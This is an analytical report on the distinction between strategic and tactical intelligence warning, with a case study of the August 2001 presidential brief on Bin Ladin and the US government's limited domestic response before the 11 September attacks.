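# Strategic and tactical warning, and why officials often fail to act on general warnings

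## What strategic and tactical warning mean

In intelligence work, warning means alerting officials to a danger while they can still act. Specialists usually distinguish between strategic and tactical warning. A strategic warning describes a danger in general terms, early enough for officials to prepare for it or prevent it. A tactical warning concerns a particular event and gives some detail about its time, place, method or perpetrator. The distinction grew out of the fear of surprise military attack, after Pearl Harbor in 1941 and through the Cold War, but it applies equally to terrorism, pandemics and the dangers of artificial intelligence. The distinction matters because officials have sometimes received a strategic warning, believed it and still done little.

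In an invented example, an interior minister receives this memo in March: "Armed groups hostile to the government have a growing interest in the country's fuel supply. Most depots have weak fences and no night guards. We expect an attack within the next few years." In October the minister receives a second memo: "Four members of one group will try to burn the tanks at North Harbour on Thursday night. They plan to enter by the rail gate."

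The minister can easily act on the October memo. Police can wait at the rail gate and a crew can empty the nearest tanks, and the operation costs little and ends on Friday. But it doesn't protect the other depots, and there isn't enough time to install a sprinkler system by Thursday.

The March memo leaves time for slower and larger measures, such as fences, guards, fire crews trained in fuel fires, and stocks spread over more sites. These are preparedness, meaning standing measures that limit harm even if the event comes as a surprise. But the minister cannot know which depot needs its fence first or when the guards can go home, and has to fund all these measures against an attack that may never come. If none comes, critics will call the memo a false alarm. The term covers any warning that no event follows, whether the analysts were mistaken or someone postponed or prevented the attack.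 An accurate warning could therefore count as a false alarm because the fences it prompted stopped the attack.

### Time, breadth and rank

Specialists disagree about what separates strategic from tactical warning. Cynthia Grabo, who spent thirty years as a strategic warning analyst for the US Department of Defense, divided them by time in *Warning Intelligence* (1987). Her definitions suit the case of an army on a border. Tactical warning is notice that an attack has begun, or that the attacking forces are moving or can no longer be called back. It goes mainly to military commanders, who have almost no time to move their own troops. Strategic warning is any judgement that reaches decision-makers while they can still take countermeasures, at least military ones and sometimes diplomatic ones. On this view, a national intelligence service that gives no warning until the last minute has failed,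 even if its final message is accurate.

Jack Davis, who had worked for the CIA since 1956, distinguished strategic from tactical warning by breadth in *Strategic Warning* (2003), written after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Tactical warning concerns a specific incident, and analysts look for evidence of who will strike, at what target, when and how. Strategic warning concerns a change in the level or character of a threat, well before anyone can point to a specific incident, and it rests largely on inference. It is meant to help officials choose which of many plausible dangers to prepare defences against. Davis compares the official to a homeowner who cannot know when a burglar will come. Good lighting may still deter the burglar, strong locks may prevent entry, and an alarm may cut the burglary short. The homeowner has to pay for all this without being sure of any burglary, and perhaps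 put up with ridicule from the household.

Other writers distinguish the two by who receives the warning. Proctor (2024), in *The Warning Renaissance*, a study for the US National Intelligence University, describes a 1974 primer that directed strategic warning to the president and tactical warning to military commanders. John Gentry and Joseph Gordon, whose *Strategic Warning Intelligence* (2019) is one of the field's main textbooks, likewise define strategic warning as a process of alerting senior leaders to threats and opportunities that require a policy decision. In *Does Strategic Warning Intelligence Matter?*, a review of that textbook, Manosevitz, a serving intelligence officer, objected that mid-level officials need such warnings at least as much, because they often bring the decision to the leaders. The objection seems right, and it shows that rank is a weak test, since the March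 memo is still the same kind of warning when the minister hands it to a deputy.

Some definitions specify time ranges. According to Proctor, Gentry and Gordon place strategic warning between six months and two years before the event. The 2017 handbook of the Defense Warning Network, the Pentagon's formal warning apparatus, places strategic warning months to years ahead, "operational" warning typically days to weeks ahead, and tactical warning hours ahead or less. A warning of a war four months away is therefore strategic under the handbook's definition but too late to count as strategic under Gentry and Gordon's.

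### Lead time and specificity

Much of this disagreement comes from treating lead time and specificity as one property of a warning. Lead time is the interval between the warning and the event. Specificity is how much detail the warning gives about the event's time, place, method or perpetrator. Warnings tend to become more specific as the event approaches, because the attacker's plans become more definite, but an early warning can be specific and a late one vague, as four messages about the fuel depots show.

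| Message | Specificity | Lead time | Grabo's term | Davis's term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armed groups will probably attack the fuel supply in the next few years | Low | Years | Strategic | Strategic |
| One group has chosen North Harbour and will strike on next year's national holiday | High | Ten months | Strategic | Tactical |
| An attack on some depot is likely within two days | Low | Two days | Depends on whether the attackers have set out | Strategic in breadth, but late |
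| Four people are on their way to burn the tanks at North Harbour | High | Hours | Tactical | Tactical |

Grabo would call the message about the holiday plot strategic because the government has ten months to respond, while Davis would call it tactical because it identifies an incident. The two-day message is hard to classify under either definition. It is general enough to be strategic in Davis's sense, but Davis also expects strategic warning to arrive well before the event.

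This report follows Davis in classifying warnings as strategic or tactical by their content, and it states lead time separately. The two-day message is therefore a strategic warning with a very short lead time, long enough to post extra guards but far too short to build fences. This report uses "category-level warning", a working term that doesn't come from the literature, for the least specific strategic warnings, which identify a kind of harm but no event, actor or date. The March memo is almost this general, but it mentions "armed groups", so the minister knows what type of actor to look for.

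Keeping lead time separate also has a practical advantage, because analysts find it hard to estimate. Grabo gives several reasons. The most visible preparations, such as large troop movements, may finish well before the supplies arrive, so analysts may warn of an imminent attack too soon. Bad weather, quarrels between services, hesitation among the leaders or an offer of mediation may delay an operation. An attacker can also plant a false date. A defender with ample strategic warning may therefore still misjudge the day and place of an attack. Grabo's example is the Allied landing in Normandy in 1944, which achieved tactical surprise against an enemy fully prepared for an invasion.

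Davis argued that because even good intelligence services will sometimes miss a specific plot, strategic warning has to prompt preparations that limit the damage. It also makes tactical warning more likely, because a government that takes a general danger seriously gives its agencies the resources to look for particular attacks. Grabo likewise argued that without strategic warning, nobody may direct intelligence collection towards the threat, and commanders may then ignore or misread the last-minute signs.

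### Indicators and watch levels

Analysts try to move from a general warning to a specific one by watching indicators, which are observable signs, chosen in advance, that a danger is growing or near. For a military attack the signs are fairly concrete, such as whether the adversary has mobilised, moved units from their home bases to forward positions, or begun requisitioning transport. Grabo thought political signs were much less dependable, because an attack requires few political steps and a closed society can hide most of them. Even a positive sign only suggests a danger. Proctor found that writers on the subject largely agree that a good indicator should be timely, observable, valid, reliable, stable and unique. A unique indicator is one that does not point equally well to some other development.

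US agencies began to compile such lists informally in the late 1940s, during crises such as the Soviet blockade of Berlin. The work became formal after North Korea attacked South Korea in June 1950. The attack largely surprised the agencies and surprised policymakers even more, and within weeks an interagency group, soon known as the Watch Committee, was meeting every week to review signs of hostile action. The committee reported directly to the most senior intelligence authorities and to policy officials, and for most of its existence it had a full-time research staff. The government discontinued it in 1975. A National Intelligence Officer for Warning eventually took over direction of the national warning effort, but that post no longer exists either.

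The Defense Warning Network applies the same approach using a scale of Watch Conditions, or WATCHCONs. The scale runs from 4, an environment in which a crisis could arise, through 3, a potential crisis, and 2, a probable crisis, to 1, an imminent crisis. Moving a problem from one level to the next is itself a warning to commanders. For policy, a threshold is the level of probability or evidence at which officials should take a given measure. A watch level becomes a threshold only if someone decides beforehand what to do when a problem reaches it.

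The network's handbook illustrates the scale with a funnel. At the wide end, the threat is distant and ambiguous, and officials have many options. As the threat approaches, it becomes less ambiguous and officials have less room to decide. Proctor points out that officials are less likely to act on a warning while they still have ample room, because it is ambiguous, and that warnings firm enough to prompt action tend to arrive when little room remains. This is only a tendency, and the holiday plot would be an exception, but officials who receive a general warning usually face this problem.

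Proctor objects that the funnel assumes steady progress towards the event. Real threats often don't develop that way. A quiet situation can become a crisis after a single shock. A country's economy can seem a month from collapse for three years. An army can hold larger and more realistic exercises every summer until its neighbours stop paying attention, then attack under cover of one. In each of these cases, even a correctly set watch level is a poor guide to how much time officials have left.

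### From issue to action

A warning has an effect only if someone issues it and the right official receives it, believes it and acts on it. Davis used almost this sequence to describe the months before 11 September 2001. Davis judged from the public record that the agencies gave strategic warning and that policy officials received and believed it, but that protective measures in proportion to the danger did not follow. The most famous message of that period is an August 2001 article in the President's Daily Brief (PDB), a short daily set of intelligence articles for the US president and a few senior officials.

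The warning-response gap is the failure to act adequately on a warning that the responsible officials have received. A warning counts as received only when the decision-maker knows that it is one, as Grabo insisted. Yet Proctor found that many warnings still go out inside slides or routine reports in the hope that somebody will notice them.

Whether officials believe a warning depends partly on the evidence and partly on their receptivity, which is how ready they are to hear, believe and use it. Henry Kissinger, as national security adviser, is reputed to have told intelligence officers, "You warned me, but you didn't convince me." Officials can also believe a warning to different degrees. Davis reports that some observers describe the warnings before September 2001 as "inconvenient," meaning that senior officials accepted that the threat was real but were less committed to that conclusion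 than they might have been if they had reached it themselves.

Opinions differ on what counts as acting on a warning. Older writers tended to hold that a warning succeeds only if it leads someone to do something. The intelligence officers whom Proctor consulted in 2023 overwhelmingly preferred a weaker test, under which a warning succeeds if it prompts a decision, including a decision to do nothing. Bjørn Grønning and Stig Stenslie of the Norwegian Intelligence School likewise write, in an article for KCSI, an intelligence-studies centre at King's College London, that a conscious and informed decision not to respond is enough. The weaker test suits intelligence services, which are not supposed to recommend policy, but it is a little too generous for judging governments, since an informed decision can still be a bad one. A minister who works out what the fences would cost and finds a better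 use for the money may have responded adequately to the March memo, but one who plans to look at it after the budget has not.

When harm does follow, the first step is to establish where the process failed. *Contemporary Intelligence Warning Cases* (Proctor, 2025) reviews a book of sixteen recent warning cases for the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*. It describes two types of failure that the book's editors, Grønning and Stenslie, distinguish. In a Type A failure, the intelligence service fails to detect the threat or to warn policymakers of it. In a Type B failure, the service warns policymakers but they do not act. The warning-response gap is a Type B failure, and more spies or better satellites would not by themselves close it.

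Yugoslavia is a fairly clear example of Type B. In October 1990, US intelligence warned that the country was close to collapse. According to Manosevitz's summary of the case in Gentry and Gordon's textbook, the warning was accurate, but senior policymakers ignored it because it was unwelcome.

The Hamas attack on Israel of 7 October 2023 looks more like Type A. Israeli services had intelligence on training assaults against replicas of Israeli installations, and they knew that Hamas intended to raid Israel and abduct its citizens. By one account that Grønning and Stenslie cite, senior intelligence officers disregarded the reports because they assumed that Hamas would avoid provoking a counterattack, and the head of military intelligence later admitted that the services had failed to warn. But foreign partners had told Israel to expect "something big" from Hamas soon, so Israel did receive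 a general warning of sorts. The two types help assign responsibility, but a single case can involve both kinds of failure.

### The case for dropping the two words

In a 2024 study, Proctor argues that intelligence services should stop dividing warning into strategic and tactical. Proctor used grounded theory, a method in which a researcher labels passages of text with short codes and builds concepts from them. Coding official manuals, articles and book chapters on warning produced 169 distinct codes. Proctor then consulted 11 intelligence officers and added notes from a May 2023 workshop of about 25 intelligence and law-enforcement staff. This raised the total to 265 codes but left the four main themes unchanged, which Proctor took as a sign that enough data had been collected.

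Proctor's study is good evidence of how people who produce warnings talk about them, but weaker evidence for a reform. Proctor, a former senior analyst in the Defense Warning Network, accepts that another researcher using the same material would very likely arrive at a different scheme. Because the participants produced warnings rather than received them, the study cannot show whether a new vocabulary would make a minister or a president more likely to respond.

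Still, several of the complaints are persuasive. People have never agreed on where the line between strategic and tactical warning runs, and they waste time arguing over whether an event such as the attacks of September 2001 was "strategic". If strategic warning is defined as covering six months to two years, an office can use that as an excuse to decline a problem that seems five months or five years away. A single time band also doesn't suit every danger. Warning of an invasion may play out over months, whereas warning about a new technology may call for research and investment years in advance. And because the word "strategic" carries prestige, whatever falls outside it can look less important. Proctor notes the counterargument that this prestige helps to win staff and money for work that managers otherwise neglect, but thinks the harm outweighs the benefit.

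Proctor proposes replacing strategic and tactical warning with four functions. In exploratory warning, analysts survey the full range of possible threats and identify those that deserve attention, to inform strategy and the allocation of resources. In transition warning, they continuously monitor a threat they have already identified, using scenarios and indicators to detect when it goes from possible to probable. Dynamic warning supports fast, detailed decisions in a crisis. Explicit warning runs alongside the other three and means getting the message across to a particular person with the power to act. In the fuel case, the analysts who first noticed the interest in depots were doing exploratory work, those who then followed the group were doing transition work, and the October memo belongs to the dynamic phase. Making sure that the minister understood the March memo as a warning would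 have been a separate task, that of explicit warning.

The main gain from Proctor's scheme is that it makes someone responsible for communication, which the strategic/tactical pair leaves out even though some of the worst failures happen there. The scheme also covers the long period between a first general alert and the final hours, where the old terms are most confusing.

Replacing the old distinction with Proctor's four functions loses a simple way to describe a message. The functions sort the work that analysts do, and the same function can produce very different warnings. Transition work on the fuel depots, for example, might yield "the risk is rising" one month and a name and a date the next. Anyone studying whether officials respond better to specific warnings than to general ones needs words for that difference. The old distinction is also still in use. Proctor concedes that dynamic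 warning is more or less what people now mean by tactical warning, and a year later the review of Grønning and Stenslie's book used the traditional terms throughout, remarking that its sixteen cases fit Davis's version of them best.

One of those cases suggests why the distinction remains useful. Norwegian officials received a strategic warning that Russia was interested in acquiring sensitive technology by buying companies. The warning identified no particular sale to block, and lawmakers responded by giving the government broad powers to intervene in activities that put national security at risk. Less than three years later, tactical warning had identified a specific deal, the sale of Bergen Engines, an engine maker whose products Norwegian services thought would be of great military value to Moscow. The government used its new powers to stop the sale in March 2021.

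## The August 2001 brief on Bin Ladin and what the government did with it

In the summer of 2001 the US government also had a general warning, much more insistent than Norway's. Intelligence officers believed that al Qaeda, the Islamist group Usama Bin Ladin led from Afghanistan, was about to attack Americans on a large scale. US agencies reacted quickly overseas but did very little at home. On 11 September al Qaeda hijackers killed nearly 3,000 people in the United States.

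The fullest public account of those months is *The System Was Blinking Red*, a chapter in the 2004 report of the 9/11 Commission, the bipartisan body that investigated the attacks.

### From the spring reports to the August lull

Al Qaeda had already bombed two US embassies in East Africa in 1998 and the destroyer Cole in Yemen in 2000. Fragmentary reports of further plots reached Washington all the time, and in the spring of 2001 they came more often than at any time since the alert over the millennium celebrations. At the end of March the intelligence agencies issued an advisory that Sunni extremists posed a heightened threat to US facilities and personnel. The CIA repeatedly warned that Abu Zubaydah, a Bin Ladin lieutenant, was planning an operation, perhaps in Israel, Saudi Arabia or India.

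A few of the spring reports did concern the United States. In early May a man walked into an FBI office and described a plan to attack London, Boston and New York, but his account was later discredited. In mid-May an anonymous caller told a US embassy that Bin Ladin supporters were planning an attack in the United States with explosives, but nobody could corroborate the tip. Reporting in late May described a possible hostage plot, perhaps involving a hijacked aircraft, to free prisoners such as Omar Abdel Rahman, the "Blind Sheikh", who was serving a life sentence for a 1993 plot to blow up sites in New York. President George W. Bush heard many such reports in his morning briefings, but all the specific threats in those briefings were overseas.

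On 29 May, Richard Clarke, the counterterrorism coordinator at the National Security Council (NSC), wrote to Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, that attacks were likely and that afterwards "we will wonder what more we could have done to stop them." That month, the head of the CIA's Counterterrorist Center told Rice that the threat was 7 on a scale of 10, compared with 8 at the millennium.

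The reports surged again in June and July. On 22 June the CIA told all its station chiefs that al Qaeda might carry out a suicide attack on a US target within days. On 28 June Clarke told Rice that analysts at four agencies agreed with him that a major attack was likely in July. According to one report, something "very, very, very, very" big was about to happen. Some officials suspected a deception. Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy secretary of defense, questioned the reporting, and one theory was that Bin Ladin wanted to study the US reaction. George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, replied that the reporting was convincing, and he later told the Commission that "the system was blinking red." A senior official at the Counterterrorist Center recalled that he and a colleague had considered resigning so they could go public.

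The reports then became less frequent. The Fourth of July, which many officials had feared, passed quietly. By mid-July there were signs that Bin Ladin had postponed his plans, perhaps by two months, but had not given them up. On 27 July Clarke told Rice that the spike in reports had ended and urged her to keep readiness high through the August holidays. An advisory of 3 August concluded that the threat would probably continue indefinitely. This was sensible, but it didn't tell agencies when they could relax or give them a reason to do more that week than the week before.

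### The seventeen sentences of the brief

During the spring and summer, the president asked his briefers several times whether any of the threats pointed to the United States. The CIA answered with an article in the President's Daily Brief of 6 August, titled "Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US". It was the brief's 36th item that year on Bin Ladin or al Qaeda, and the first about a possible attack inside the country. Two of the CIA analysts involved saw the article as a chance to convey their view that this danger was current and serious.

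The article has 17 sentences. In order, they cover the following ground.

| Sentences | Content | Type |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Bin Ladin has wanted to attack in the US since 1997. He hinted at this on US television, told followers in 1998 that he wanted to retaliate in Washington for US missile strikes, and planned to exploit an Egyptian militant's access to the country. | Intention |
| 5–8 | A 1999 plot against Los Angeles airport may have been his first serious attempt. The plotter, Ahmed Ressam, told the FBI that the idea was his own, that Abu Zubaydah helped and had a US attack of his own in mind in 1998, and that Bin Ladin knew of the airport plot. | History |
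| 9–10 | The embassy bombings of 1998 show that Bin Ladin prepares years ahead and that setbacks do not deter him. His associates were watching the embassies by 1993, and the plot survived arrests in 1997. | History |
| 11–13 | Al Qaeda members, some of them US citizens, have lived in or visited the US for years and apparently have a support structure there. In 1998 a source described a New York cell that was recruiting young Muslim Americans. | Mostly history |
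| 14 | The CIA cannot corroborate some "more sensational" reports, such as one from 1998 that Bin Ladin wanted to hijack a US aircraft to free Abdel Rahman and others. | History, with a caution |
| 15 | FBI information since then shows suspicious activity consistent with preparations for hijackings or other attacks, including recent surveillance of federal buildings in New York. | Current sign |
| 16 | The FBI is conducting about 70 full investigations that it considers related to Bin Ladin. | Reassurance |
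| 17 | The CIA and FBI are investigating the May call to the embassy about an attack with explosives. | Current sign, with some reassurance |

Only the last three sentences of the brief report activity in 2001, and the evidence of Bin Ladin's intentions stops at 1998. The history was still useful, particularly the passage on the embassies. It showed that a quiet August was no evidence that the danger had passed, but the president had to draw that conclusion himself.

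Because the article became so famous, the Commission checked each claim in it. Its findings, published in the endnotes (the 9/11 Commission's *911Report Notes*), cast doubt on the article's current material. The only recent report that mentioned hijackings came from a walk-in source whom investigators judged a fabricator. The "surveillance" in New York was a man taking four photographs before an appointment at an immigration office, which shared a building with part of the FBI's New York office. He said the pictures were for a co-worker in Indiana, who fled when he learned of the FBI's questions and was found to have forged identity papers. After two years the FBI still didn't know who the co-worker was, but it had found no link to terrorism.

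The brief's figure of 70 investigations was also unreliable. The FBI had counted each individual in a case separately and included inquiries into fund-raising. One investigation concerned a dead person, four concerned people who had long been in custody, and eight had closed well before August. The CIA added the figure after an FBI analyst had reviewed a draft of the brief. The president later told the 9/11 Commission that he had found the figure heartening. In *Foresight—and Hindsight*, the chapter of its 2004 report that draws lessons from the attacks, the Commission complained that "no one looked behind the curtain" and that the CIA had simply repeated the FBI's number.

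The article's general claim that Bin Ladin was determined to attack in the United States was right, but its current details were mostly wrong or inflated. Better checking would have removed some of its false alarms and also its main reassurance.

The article gave no date or definite target, although it mentioned Washington and New York. It left open whether the method would be hijackings, explosives or "other types of attacks". It named the organisation, which made it a little more specific than a category-level warning, but it was plainly a strategic warning, not a tactical one. It also recommended no action, which is normal for an intelligence product. More surprisingly, it gave no estimate of likelihood. The two analysts believed that the threat was current and serious, but they did not say so in any of the 17 sentences. A reader had to infer it from the title and from the word "Nevertheless"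 at the start of the sentence about suspicious activity.

Some older briefs had been more vivid. On 11 September 2026 the CIA released 71 PDB products about al Qaeda, covering the years before the attacks and the day after them. *CIA releases dozens of presidential daily briefs on bin Laden and al-Qaida* (Kinnard, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes several that went to President Bill Clinton in 1998. That September, the briefers wrote that Bin Ladin would prefer to strike in Washington and that al Qaeda might fly an aircraft full of explosives into a US city. In December they reported that conspirators had got past security in a trial run at a New York airport and that some members of the network had received hijack training.

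The August 2001 article mentions Bin Ladin's wish to strike in Washington but leaves out the explosives flight, the trial run and the hijack training. The only hijacking plot it describes is the one to free prisoners. Omitting the explosives flight was defensible because, according to the 9/11 Commission, the report of it came from a man who had walked into a US consulate in East Asia, and nobody could corroborate it. Still, President Bush received a vaguer description of possible methods than President Clinton had received three years earlier.

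### The version for other officials

Before the attacks, only six people in the Bush administration received the PDB. Clarke, the attorney general and the FBI director received a less sensitive publication, the Senior Executive Intelligence Brief, which usually covered the same subjects with less detail. The *Senior Executive Intelligence Brief* (2001) of 7 August has the same title as the president's article and most of the same history, but it ends with the recruitment in New York in 1998. It omits the last four sentences of the president's version, which mentioned hijackings, surveillance of federal buildings, the call to the embassy and the 70 investigations.

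According to the 9/11 Commission, John McLaughlin, the deputy director of central intelligence, later said the CIA had left the material out because it wanted to protect continuing investigations, had received the FBI's information only orally, and had no clear rules about what the wider brief could contain. The omission probably kept few new facts from the recipients, since the FBI had supplied most of the omitted material and Clarke's staff had already discussed the embassy call in May. But it made the danger look older than it did in the president's copy, and the attorney general and the FBI director were best placed to order action at home.

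No interagency meeting followed either version. The president could not recall discussing the article with John Ashcroft, the attorney general. Late in August a foreign intelligence service reported that Abu Zubaydah was considering attacks in the United States, but again gave no target, time or method. Tenet visited the president in Texas on 17 August and attended several of his briefings from 31 August on, but the 9/11 Commission found no sign that the president and his top advisers discussed the possibility of a domestic attack again before 11 September.

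### The response abroad and at home

The United States and other governments acted quickly overseas. On 21 June US Central Command put its troops in six countries on the highest level of protection. The Fifth Fleet left its port in Bahrain, the Marines halted an exercise in Jordan, and the State Department closed the embassy in Yemen. Emergency teams were ready to fly out at four hours' notice. By early July Tenet had asked about 20 foreign intelligence services to detain particular al Qaeda members and harass the group's cells. Several governments made arrests, which may have averted attacks on two or three US embassies. When the G-8 leaders met in Genoa later that month, Italy closed the airspace over the city and set up anti-aircraft batteries at the airport.

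The main domestic event was a meeting on 5 July, where Clarke and the CIA briefed representatives of the immigration service, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the Coast Guard, the Secret Service, Customs and the FBI. The briefing dealt mainly with threats overseas. Attendees recalled being told not to pass the information on, and took this to mean that they could tell their superiors but not alert field offices. An NSC official remembered asking them to "do what you can" within the limits of classification, but nobody asked the agencies what they planned to do. The immigration representative asked for a summary she could send to field offices but never got one. The Customs representative sent a general advisory anyway, using only past cases such as Ressam's.

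CIA officers briefed Ashcroft the same day. They told him that a significant attack was imminent and that he should expect little further warning, but they covered only threats outside the country. Four days later, 37 officials from 27 agencies met to discuss the security of federal buildings and were told to "exercise extreme vigilance."

The FBI's messages were no more concrete. In April headquarters had asked its field offices for information about Sunni extremists, without suggesting a threat inside the country. On 2 July it told federal, state and local agencies that it had no credible information about an attack in the United States, though it could not rule one out, and asked them to be vigilant and report suspicious activity. On 19 July Thomas Pickard, the acting director, told the heads of the field offices to have evidence teams ready to investigate if an attack happened, but he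 did not ask them to look for plots.

Rice believed that the FBI had ordered all 56 field offices to step up surveillance of suspected terrorists and contact their informants. Apart from the April message, the FBI could find no record of such an order. The 9/11 Commission spoke to two people who would have carried out such an order. A supervisor of an international terrorism squad in Washington had been unaware of any increased threat that summer, and the head of the Miami office learned of it only after the attacks.

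The FAA could order airlines to change their procedures, but the few directives it issued that summer did not tighten security at checkpoints or on board aircraft. Otherwise it relied on information circulars, which did not require airlines to act. Of the eight it issued between 2 July and 11 September, five highlighted possible threats overseas. An earlier circular, which warned of a hijacking to free prisoners held in the United States, expired on 22 August. The FAA had also given airlines and airports a CD-ROM that mentioned suicide hijackings, with the comment that there was fortunately no indication that any group was thinking of them.

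The 9/11 Commission attributed the contrast partly to the content of the reports. Specific details in the reports usually concerned targets overseas, and when a report did not specify a place, officials presumed that the attack would again come abroad. Information about overseas threats also came mainly from intercepted communications, which officials trusted more than the human sources behind nearly all the domestic reports.

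The Commission's other explanation is that the domestic agencies had no plan and nobody to direct them. Roger Cressey, who worked for Clarke, said agencies operating overseas had a "playbook" for such alerts and needed no instructions. The domestic agencies had no playbook, and nobody told them to write one. Stephen Hadley, Rice's deputy, said neither he nor Rice thought it was their job to coordinate domestic agencies. Ashcroft assumed the FBI was doing what was necessary. Pickard claimed Ashcroft had told him he did not want to hear about the threats any more. Ashcroft denied it, and the Commission could not settle the matter.

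The lack of a plan probably mattered more. Many overseas reports were also vague, often referring to a region or to US "interests" in general, but military commanders and ambassadors knew how to respond to a vague alert. Clarke wrote to Rice four days after the attacks that the domestic agencies, including the FAA, had known that his group expected a major attack and thought it might come in the United States. If Clarke was right, those agencies had received the general warning but had no procedure for acting on it.

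The September plot also fell between the agencies' areas of responsibility, because the hijackers were foreigners who had come to the United States to attack it. The foreign intelligence agencies were watching for attacks abroad, while the domestic agencies were waiting for evidence about cells already settled in the country.

### The leads that nobody connected to the warning

Senior officials worried about an attack but did not know where it would happen, while lower-level staff had information about some of the people involved. The best lead concerned Khalid al Mihdhar and Nawaf al Hazmi, two future hijackers. In January 2000 the CIA had tracked Mihdhar to a meeting of suspected terrorists in Kuala Lumpur. It knew he had a US visa, and a cable in March 2000 reported that Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles. The CIA did not put Mihdhar on the State Department's watchlist, and the Commission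 found no evidence that anyone told the FBI about Hazmi's flight.

On 11 June 2001 a CIA analyst met FBI agents in New York who were investigating the Cole bombing. An FBI colleague showed the agents surveillance photographs from Kuala Lumpur, and they asked why anyone had been following the men in them. The CIA analyst knew about Mihdhar's visa but did not mention it, and later said he was not authorised to answer the FBI's questions about CIA information. Two days after the meeting, Mihdhar received a new visa. He flew to New York on 4 July, the day officials had most feared an attack.

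A colleague asked an FBI analyst on loan to the CIA to review the Kuala Lumpur material in her free time. She found the cables about the two men and, on 21 August, grasped their importance. The next day the immigration service told her that Mihdhar had entered the country in July, and both names went on the watchlist on 24 August. A second FBI analyst asked the New York office to find Mihdhar, but she marked the request "Routine", which gave the office 30 days to respond. She also misunderstood the rules that separated intelligence work from criminal investigations, and told an experienced agent on the Cole case that he could not take part. The office gave the search to an agent who had never handled a counterterrorism lead. He began by checking local databases and a hotel, and asked the Los Angeles office for help on 11 September.

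On 15 August, the FBI in Minneapolis opened an investigation into Zacarias Moussaoui, a French national who knew little about flying but was paying to learn to "take off and land" a Boeing 747. Immigration officers arrested him for overstaying his visa. The case agent suspected that Moussaoui was planning to hijack a plane and wanted to search his laptop, but headquarters thought there was too little evidence for a warrant. A headquarters agent complained that the Minneapolis office was trying to get people "spun up". The Minneapolis supervisor agreed that he was, and said he wanted to stop someone from flying a plane into the World Trade Center, but the headquarters agent dismissed the idea.

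Tenet heard about Moussaoui's arrest on 23 August, in a briefing called "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly". He saw no link to al Qaeda and regarded the case as the FBI's, so he did not raise it with the White House. Pickard, who ran the FBI, did not hear about the arrest until 11 September.

The Phoenix memo might have made Moussaoui look more alarming. In July an FBI agent in Phoenix, Arizona, had written to headquarters and the New York office that Bin Ladin might be sending students to US aviation schools. He had noticed that many people of interest to investigators were attending such schools in Arizona. He recommended that the FBI compile a list of the schools, contact them, discuss his theory with the intelligence agencies and seek visa information on applicants. The headquarters managers he addressed the memo to did not see it before the attacks. His concern was closer to a bomb on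 an aircraft, and he did not predict suicide pilots. The Commission doubted that prompt action on the memo would have uncovered the plot.

A cable the CIA circulated on 12 June came closer to the actual plot than the better-known August brief did. It mentioned that Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who was in fact directing the September operation, was recruiting people to travel to the United States and join colleagues already there for terrorist attacks. The CIA included this information among biographical notes on Bin Ladin's associates and did not label it as a threat. The case fits Proctor's complaint that warnings go out inside routine reports.

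None of the people handling these leads connected them to the alarm in Washington. The 9/11 Commission attributed this to a gap in analysis. After Pearl Harbor, US intelligence had developed a method for avoiding surprise: imagine how an enemy might attack, identify indicators of the most dangerous possibilities, collect information on those indicators, and prepare defences. The Counterterrorist Center never applied this method to the use of aircraft as weapons. Suspected terrorists learning to fly large jets would have been an obvious indicator, but nobody had asked the FBI or the CIA to look for it, so the news from Phoenix and Minneapolis did not prompt a warning. The Commission concluded that the old methods "were not really tried." The Center had created a branch for strategic assessments in July 2001, but its chief did not start work until 10 September.

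This seriously qualifies Grabo's and Davis's idea that strategic warning improves the chances of tactical warning. Strategic warning can help in this way only if someone turns the general danger into a list of specific things to look for. In 2001 the analysts who warned of a major attack did not give the field offices such a list.

It is uncertain whether better work on the leads would have stopped the attacks. Mihdhar and Hazmi had used their true names in the United States, and the Commission thought that investigators with more resources, a different approach and some luck might have found them. The authorities could then have held them on immigration violations or as witnesses in the Cole case, which might have derailed the plan. But neither was one of the pilots, and al Qaeda had already adapted when other operatives failed to enter the country. Publicity about Moussaoui's arrest might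 also have disrupted the operation.

### The dispute over who failed

President Bush told the Commission in April 2004 that the August article was historical and that he had known since taking office that al Qaeda was dangerous. He added that if his advisers had told him of a cell in the United States, they would have moved to deal with it. The government released notes of that interview only in 2022, with parts still blacked out (Han, 2022, *9/11 Commission's 2004 Interview of Bush and Cheney Declassified*). A White House fact sheet (2004) made a similar defence, stressing that the article did not warn of the September attacks or discuss aircraft as weapons, and that it contained only two pieces of recent information, neither with any known link to the plot.

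The defence describes the text mostly fairly, but it treats the article as a failed tactical warning, when its subject was whether al Qaeda might attack inside the United States at all. The president had asked that question, and the answer was yes. On 6 August nobody could know that the embassy call would lead nowhere. According to the article, al Qaeda members had lived in the country for years and apparently had a support structure there. Clarke had also told Rice at least twice that sleeper cells were probably present. The president could reasonably say that he had no address to send the FBI to, but it is harder to accept that nobody had raised the possibility of a cell.

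The 9/11 Commission blamed failures of imagination, policy, capabilities and management, and did not single out one person or agency. This was partly deliberate. The Commission's executive director, Zelikow, later explained in *The Twilight War* that the commissioners had wanted above all to understand what happened and why. Failure of imagination became the best-known of the four. Presidents Clinton and Bush both told the Commission that they understood Bin Ladin was a danger, but the Commission doubted that either fully grasped how many people al Qaeda might kill, or how soon. Even Clarke, in a 4 September note asking Rice to imagine the day after an attack, wrote of hundreds of dead Americans, not thousands.

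The word "imagination" is misleading when applied to the method of attack, though, because the Commission's own evidence shows that several people had imagined something close to it. FAA analysts had described a suicide hijacking in 1999 but judged it unlikely, because it would leave no chance to bargain for prisoners. In 1998 Clarke had run an exercise in which terrorists loaded a small jet with explosives and flew it towards Washington. Military planners had considered an exercise in which a hijacked airliner crashed into the Pentagon, but dropped it as too unrealistic. None of these people had the job of turning the scenario into new rules for airlines or new plans for air defence.

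Others think this excuses policymakers too easily. Michael Morell, a former CIA officer, said in CBS News' *Michael Morell on 9/11, the CIA and Afghanistan, Part 1* that the agency had given its "loudest and most persistent warning" on any issue in its history about al Qaeda, and described its leaders' frustration at White House inaction. Paul Pillar, another CIA veteran, holds that the attacks occurred despite strong strategic warning, and the intelligence scholar Stephen Marrin likewise attributes the failure to policy rather than strategic analysis. Seet argues more moderately in *Did the Terrorist Attacks of 11 September 2001 Confirm the Thesis* that the agencies gave political and strategic warning but no tactical warning of the plot, and that the surprise was as much a failure of policy response as of tactical warning.

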